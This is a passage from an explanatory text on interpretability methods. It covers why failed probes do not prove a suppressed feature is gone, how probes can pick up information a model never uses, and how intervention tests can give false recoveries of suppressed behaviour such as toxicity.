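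In that experiment, the researchers froze the part of the network that does the compressing. When they let it train at full speed as well, restoring the bias no longer helped, and the score of a simple linear probe for B fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible probes could still detect traces of B, though a developer who saw only the first two results might reasonably have concluded that it was gone. A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, with that amount of training data, didn't find the trait. None of this has been shown for language models, but a failed probe would probably prove no more in a larger and less transparent network.

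Even when a probe succeeds, the model may never use the information the probe finds. For example, a classifier could probably tell from a model's activity whether the user's name starts with a vowel, because the name is in the prompt, even if no answer depends on it. A flexible probe can also learn to compute the information on its own from the raw input. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by training their probes only on sequences without deleted rules, then testing them on sequences with a deleted rule. Their prediction test gave better evidence that the model used the information, because it had to interpret the deleted rules to predict the last token well.

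Another way to test whether a model uses a feature is to change its internals and watch its answers, but this can produce a false recovery. In one test, Samanta and colleagues made the suppressed network treat negative scores for B as positive. Its output for B rose, as if the feature had come back, but the network now responded more strongly to inputs that contained A instead. It scored 0.159, much worse than guessing. Lee and colleagues' tenfold amplification needs a similar check. If the model had recovered its old behaviour, it should be toxic on the prompts that used to provoke toxicity, but no more toxic than before on harmless ones.
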